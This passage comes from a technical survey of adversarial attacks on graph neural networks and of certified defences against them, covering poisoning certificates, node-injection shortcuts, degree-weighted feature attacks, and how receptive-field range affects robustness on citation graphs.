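The word's value at *f* is now zero, so the gradient is zero throughout training. The network never learns that the word matters, and *t* loses that evidence. The deletion therefore changes the scores of *t*, even though *e* is three hops away and a two-layer network cannot carry its features that far.

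Poisoning can alter a network's weights only by altering the output of some labelled node, because the training loss sums over labelled nodes only. With 20 labels per class, PubMed has 60 labelled papers, and an average paper has about 60 others within two hops. At most about 3,600 papers, or 18% of the graph, can therefore affect the weights of a two-layer network through their features. On Cora, the same calculation gives more papers than the graph contains, so it sets no useful limit. The limit also doesn't apply to training methods that use the outputs of unlabelled nodes, such as the robust training of Zügner and Günnemann.

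Distance from the target has no role in this route. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, use the fact that a very wide two-class network gives *t* the score

$$\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of *i*, either 1 or −1, $\alpha_i$ is a non-negative number set during training, and $Q_{ti}$ measures the similarity between *t* and *i* under the network. For a linear GCN, $Q_{ti}$ is proportional to the dot product of the two nodes' averaged features. A distant labelled node therefore counts as much as a nearby one with the same averaged features.

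Evasion and poisoning certificates prove different things. Let $\theta(G)$ be the weights produced by training on $G$. An evasion certificate proves that the prediction for node $t$ is the same on $G$ and the perturbed graph $G'$ when both use $\theta(G)$. A poisoning certificate proves that the prediction is the same on $G$ with $\theta(G)$ and on $G'$ with $\theta(G')$. If an attacker has already poisoned the graph, an evasion certificate proves only that further changes won't alter a prediction that may already be wrong.

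Distant changes can do a lot of damage through training. Sabanayagam and colleagues cite a 2024 attack in which flipping one label cut a GCN's accuracy by more than 17% on a small version of Cora-ML.

### Certificates that cover training

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* introduces PGNNCert, which extends subgraph voting to poisoning by training a separate classifier on each subgraph. ST-GPA, from *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, also uses voting, but certifies against changes to labels and edges. QPCert, by Gosch and colleagues, certifies a single network against altered features. All three methods assume that the attacker acts before training.

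| Method | What the attacker may change | Classifier | Most it can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGNNCert | edges, unlabelled nodes, features | vote of 50 networks | 25 changes |
| ST-GPA | labels | vote of 80 networks | 40 flips |
| ST-GPA | edges | vote of 800 networks | 400 edges |
| ST-GPA | labels and edges | vote of 250 networks | 125 changes in total |
| QPCert | features of some nodes, each by at most δ | one very wide network | depends on δ, not on a count |

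The limits for the voting methods are half the number of votes, as in subgraph voting without retraining. Few predictions have a unanimous vote, so certified accuracy is already low near these limits.

When PGNNCert assigns edges to subgraphs by their sending node, each changed edge counts twice, so a limit of 25 covers only 12 edges. Its claim about features also fails for labelled nodes, because every subgraph keeps every node with its features. Changing a labelled node's features therefore changes the training data of all 50 networks. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* goes further and accepts PGNNCert's feature guarantee only for classifying whole graphs.

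The same work calls PGNNCert's guarantees against edge changes vacuous. In its rerun with 60 subgraphs, a network that ignores edges, and so cannot be affected by changes to them, had higher certified accuracy on every dataset. This is because the graphs are sparse. Cora-ML has 7,981 links, and when they are divided among more than about 50 subgraphs, almost no paper keeps a neighbour. Dividing the labels among 80 networks also leaves each network with few, which reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to about 40%, compared with 79% for one network trained on everything.

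ST-GPA gives each network extra labels or edges to make up for those lost in the division. To add labels, each network spreads its few labels along the graph's edges, adds the most confident results to its training labels, trains, and then repeats the step with its own confident predictions. To add edges, each network links nodes that it confidently places in the same class. No network uses another's data, so one flipped label or changed edge still affects only one vote. Accuracy without an attack recovers to about 80% when the method divides labels and 76% when it divides edges.

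However, the edge certificates protect a classifier that hardly uses the real graph. With 800 networks, each gets about ten of Cora-ML's real links and predicts almost all its other edges from features and labels. This works when linked nodes tend to share a class, and on synthetic graphs the method began to help when 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class. The method also fails to give useful joint guarantees on the smaller citation graphs, where labels and edges together allow only about ten networks.

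For labels, ST-GPA comes close to the exact method of Sabanayagam and colleagues on their own two-class version of Cora-ML. With 5% of the labels flipped, certified accuracy was 66.5% for ST-GPA and 68.7% for the exact method. With 10% flipped, ST-GPA's was higher, at 36.2% compared with 32.6%. ST-GPA can also compute label certificates for a citation graph of 169,000 papers, which is far too large for the exact method.

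QPCert replaces training with a list of conditions that the trained weights must satisfy, then searches for the worst permitted features under those conditions. The search needs two yes-or-no variables per labelled node, so Gosch and colleagues used 20 to 140 labels. On the two-class Cora-ML, with 10% of the unlabelled nodes open to attack, almost all graph networks had higher certified accuracy than a network that ignores edges for δ up to 0.1. The guarantee holds with certainty for an infinitely wide network and with high probability for a sufficiently wide finite one.

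### Virtual nodes and rewiring

A *virtual node* is an extra node linked to every real node, so all real nodes are within two hops of each other. Attali and colleagues treat adding one as a kind of *rewiring*, which replaces the original graph with another for message passing. Diffusion, which some defences use, also replaces the graph with one whose edge weights are PageRank scores.

Adding a virtual node *g* to the example graph lets a walk in a two-layer mean network go from *t* to *g* to *f*, with probability 1/4 × 1/8, or 3%. The receptive field for features is now the whole graph, but each distant node's share shrinks as the graph grows. For a Cora paper with four links, a distant paper has a weight of about 0.006%. A tenth of all papers together have a weight of 1.7%, so an attacker who can alter many nodes benefits more. New nodes can also reach every target without any links of their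 own if the software connects them to *g* automatically.

Deleting the distant edge *e*–*f*, however, still leaves *t* unchanged in a two-layer mean network, because the first-layer state of *g* is a plain average of all features, which no edge affects. With a third layer, the deletion can change *t*. Symmetric normalisation makes this possible even with two layers, because *g* then weights each node by its degree.

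A program can still evaluate a prediction locally if it stores the state of *g* at every layer and combines these states with the target's ordinary neighbourhood. After the graph changes, though, the stored states may be slightly wrong for every prediction.

When a rewiring method adds edges between real nodes, the *k*-hop limit applies to the new graph instead of the original. The attacker can also influence which edges the method adds. Suppose a rule links any two nodes whose effective resistance exceeds 4. In the example graph it links only *b* and *f*, whose resistance is 5, and *f* gets 1/9 of the influence on *t* through *b*. The attacker then adds the edge *c*–*f*, which cannot affect *t* in an ordinary two-layer mean network. This lowers the resistance between *b* and *f* to 3.67, so the rule no longer links them and the influence of *f* on *t* falls from 1/9 to zero.

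How far away a change can affect the rewiring depends on the rule. An edge's curvature score depends on nearby degrees, triangles and four-node cycles, so a rule with fixed curvature thresholds responds only to nearby changes. Effective resistance and commute time depend on the whole graph, so rules that use them can respond to distant changes. So can any method that relieves only the worst few bottlenecks, because a new bottleneck elsewhere may take the place of a nearby one. Local evaluation on the rewired graph remains exact, but the rewiring has to be run again after each change.

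### Whole-graph normalisation and attention

Some networks rescale states between layers using statistics of the whole graph. Suppose a two-layer mean network subtracts the average of all nodes' states after its first layer. In the example graph, *f* has a weight of 5/42 in that average. Node *t* is more than two hops from *f* and would otherwise give *f*'s features no weight, but the subtraction gives them a weight of −0.12. On Cora the corresponding weight would be about 0.04%. Batch normalisation, a common layer of this type, usually switches to stored statistics after training. Each prediction then depends only on the node's neighbourhood again, although the stored statistics still come from the training graph.

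Global attention, the mechanism in graph transformers, gives distant nodes much more scope. Each node takes a weighted average over all others, with weights that come from a softmax of learned scores. If one node's score is higher than the rest by *s*, and the other *N* − 1 scores are equal, its weight is

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+N-1}$$

A virtual node limits each distant node to a weight of about 1/*N*, but attention has no such limit. If one node's attention score exceeds all the others by $s$, its softmax weight reaches one half at $s=\ln(N-1)$, which is 7.9 for Cora and only 18.5 for a graph of 111 million nodes. An attacker who finds features that attract a high score can therefore dominate a prediction from anywhere in the graph, if the trained network allows scores that large.

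Attention by itself ignores edges, so graph transformers also take in descriptions of each node's position, such as its distances to other nodes, or run message passing alongside attention. One new edge can change these descriptions for many nodes. Local evaluation saves no computation, because exact attention compares every pair of nodes. That is 7 million comparisons per layer on Cora and 54 billion on Reddit.

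Voting certificates still apply because they hold for any network. With 40 label partitions and the graph transformer NodeFormer, ST-GPA's extra labels raised certified accuracy on Cora-ML from 20% to over 70%. Research on direct attacks against graph transformers is also established, and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* cites a 2025 study by Foth and colleagues. The extra risk from distant changes depends on what a network's attention has learned, and on Cora a two-layer transformer learned about the same range as a GCN.

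### Injected nodes that act as shortcuts

An attacker can also create shortcuts between distant nodes. The attack in *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) adds new nodes to the graph after training and links them to many real nodes. The attacker needs no access to the weights and sees the network's output for each node only once.

The new nodes have features of zero, so they contribute no information of their own. Let $S$ be the normalised weights between real nodes, here without self-loops, and $S_v$ the weights between real and new nodes. In the linear two-layer model, the new nodes change the outputs of the real nodes by

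$$S_v S_v^{\top} X\,\Theta$$

where $\Theta$ is the learned matrix. Each entry of $S_vS_v^\top$ adds up two-step walks from one real node to another through a new one. If a new node links to both *t* and *f*, the features of *f* reach *t* in two layers, although the two are four hops apart in the original graph. The reach rule still holds, since one end of a new edge is *t* itself. But a few new nodes with many links can put every pair of real nodes within two hops.

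The attacker moves the outputs furthest by weighting each link by the linked node's entry in the leading eigenvector of $HH^\top$, where $H = X\Theta$. The largest entries belong to nodes whose scores fit the strongest pattern in the graph. The attacker cannot see $H$, so Kohli and Sikdar use the network's outputs instead, which makes the attack somewhat weaker. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a linear GCN lost.

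| Graph | Clean accuracy | 1% new nodes | 5% new nodes | 10% new nodes | 10% new nodes, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.9% | 0.7 | 41.6 | 58.7 | 56.4 |
| Citeseer | 73.4% | 0.2 | 8.9 | 30.3 | 23.9 |
| PubMed | 83.0% | 6.3 | 35.5 | 42.1 | 38.5 |

Random weights did nearly as much damage as weights from the eigenvector, so most of the effect comes from the dense links. These links also have fractional weights, whereas a real paper either cites another or doesn't. At the 1% budget on Cora, 27 new nodes could each link to every paper with a weight of about 0.04. The attack therefore depends on software that accepts any table of weights. If the attacker can write directly into the normalised table, two new nodes can cut accuracy on Cora by 59 points. Kohli and Sikdar note that filtering the input would prevent the worst effects, and a defence that compares features could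 detect many nodes with features of zero.

### Many layers, and attacks on every node

In a very deep GCN, a node's influence on a prediction depends on its degree instead of its distance. In the example graph under the mean normalisation, *a* overtakes *t* itself in influence on *t* at eight layers. At ten layers, *f*, which is four hops away, has 5.1% of the influence on *t*.

*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* finds that degree also determines the best attack on all nodes at once, at any depth. The attacker adds a table of changes $\Delta X$ to the features, with squared entries that sum to at most $\gamma$, and tries to maximise the size of the output change $\hat A^L\,\Delta X\,W$ in a linear GCN with *L* layers. The best choice is

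$$\Delta X^\star = \sqrt{\gamma}\;\,v\,w^{\top}, \qquad v_u = \sqrt{\frac{\deg(u)}{\sum_x \deg(x)}}$$

Here *w* is the direction in feature space that the trained weights stretch most. Each node's features therefore move in the same direction, by an amount proportional to the square root of the node's degree. In the example graph, the change at *a* is 1.4 times the change at *f*.

Averaging with $\hat A$ leaves only one pattern across the nodes unchanged, the one proportional to the square root of degree, and shrinks all others. A change that follows this pattern keeps its full strength through any number of layers, so the best allocation of the change across nodes is the same at every depth.

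The result assumes that the network has no ReLU, the graph is connected, and the attacker can alter every node by any real amount. It also assumes that the attacker wants to move the outputs as a whole rather than cause the most errors. The formula does not include distance because an attack on every node has no single target to measure distance from.

For a single target *t*, the same paper derives an attack that spreads its changes in proportion to $(\hat A^L)_{tu}$, which is zero for every node *u* more than *L* hops from *t*. As *L* grows, row *t* of $\hat A^L$ approaches the square-root-of-degree pattern, so the two attacks divide their changes among the nodes in increasingly similar ways. Locality therefore limits the targeted attack in a shallow network but not in a very deep one. The two attacks still change the features in different directions, because the targeted attack aims only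 to raise the runner-up class's score at *t* relative to the correct class's score.

The formula works well on real two-layer GCNs with ReLU. A total change of length 10 spread over all of Cora, or about 0.19 for a typical paper, cut accuracy from 82.7% to 16.0%. The square-root allocation beat a uniform one at every budget on three of four citation graphs, though on PubMed a simpler attack did better at the largest budget. The targeted version flipped 23.0% of Cora targets with five word changes at the target and 19.0% with five at its neighbours. Nettack flipped 19.5% and 16.5% respectively, and took about 70 times as long.

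### Does a longer range help the attacker?

A longer range can improve accuracy even on citation graphs. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* reports 85.1% accuracy on Cora-ML for APPNP, which spreads scores by PageRank, and 78.8% for a two-layer GCN. APPNP also led by four to seven points on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. The GCN was untuned and had only eight numbers per state, so a larger, tuned GCN might narrow the gap.

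Whether more edges or a longer range makes a network more robust depends on the size of the attacker's changes. Gosch and colleagues let an attacker alter some unlabelled nodes before training and measured certified accuracy on synthetic graphs with different numbers of edges. More edges helped against small changes and hurt against large ones. On the two-class Cora-ML, lowering APPNP's restart probability, which lengthens its range, gave better guarantees for changes below about 0.1 and worse ones above that.

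Suppose an attacker controls a random tenth of the nodes and shifts each by the same amount in the same harmful direction. A prediction flips when the average it is based on moves by more than its margin.

| Shift at each altered node | Predictions flipped, average over 5 nodes | Predictions flipped, average over all nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 margins | 8% | 0% |
| 8 margins | 41% | 0% |
| 12 margins | 41% | 100% |

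With a short range, 59% of nodes have no altered node in their average, so no shift of any size can flip their predictions. The others flip under a weaker attack, because a single altered node makes up a fifth of their average. With a long range, every node's average shifts by the same small amount, so all predictions hold until the attack is strong enough to flip them all.

If the attacker can alter every node, range hardly matters. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* computed its attack on a GCN and applied it to four other architectures, including APPNP and the network of Xu and colleagues that combines all layers. On Cora-ML, the GCN lost 57 points of accuracy and the others lost 56 to 58. On graphs with binary word features, the attack did only 21% to 69% as much damage to the other networks as to the GCN, because the networks had learned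 different feature directions.

A longer range can also protect a target from changes in its own neighbourhood. In experiments by Tao and colleagues, an attacker limited to adding one node near the target fooled the longer-range APPNP much less often than a GCN.

All of these comparisons use citation graphs, Wikipedia pages or synthetic graphs, where labels can mostly be predicted from nearby nodes. They are therefore weak evidence of how much robustness a network would lose on a task like those of City-Networks, where the answer depends on nodes dozens of hops away and the network needs a long range.
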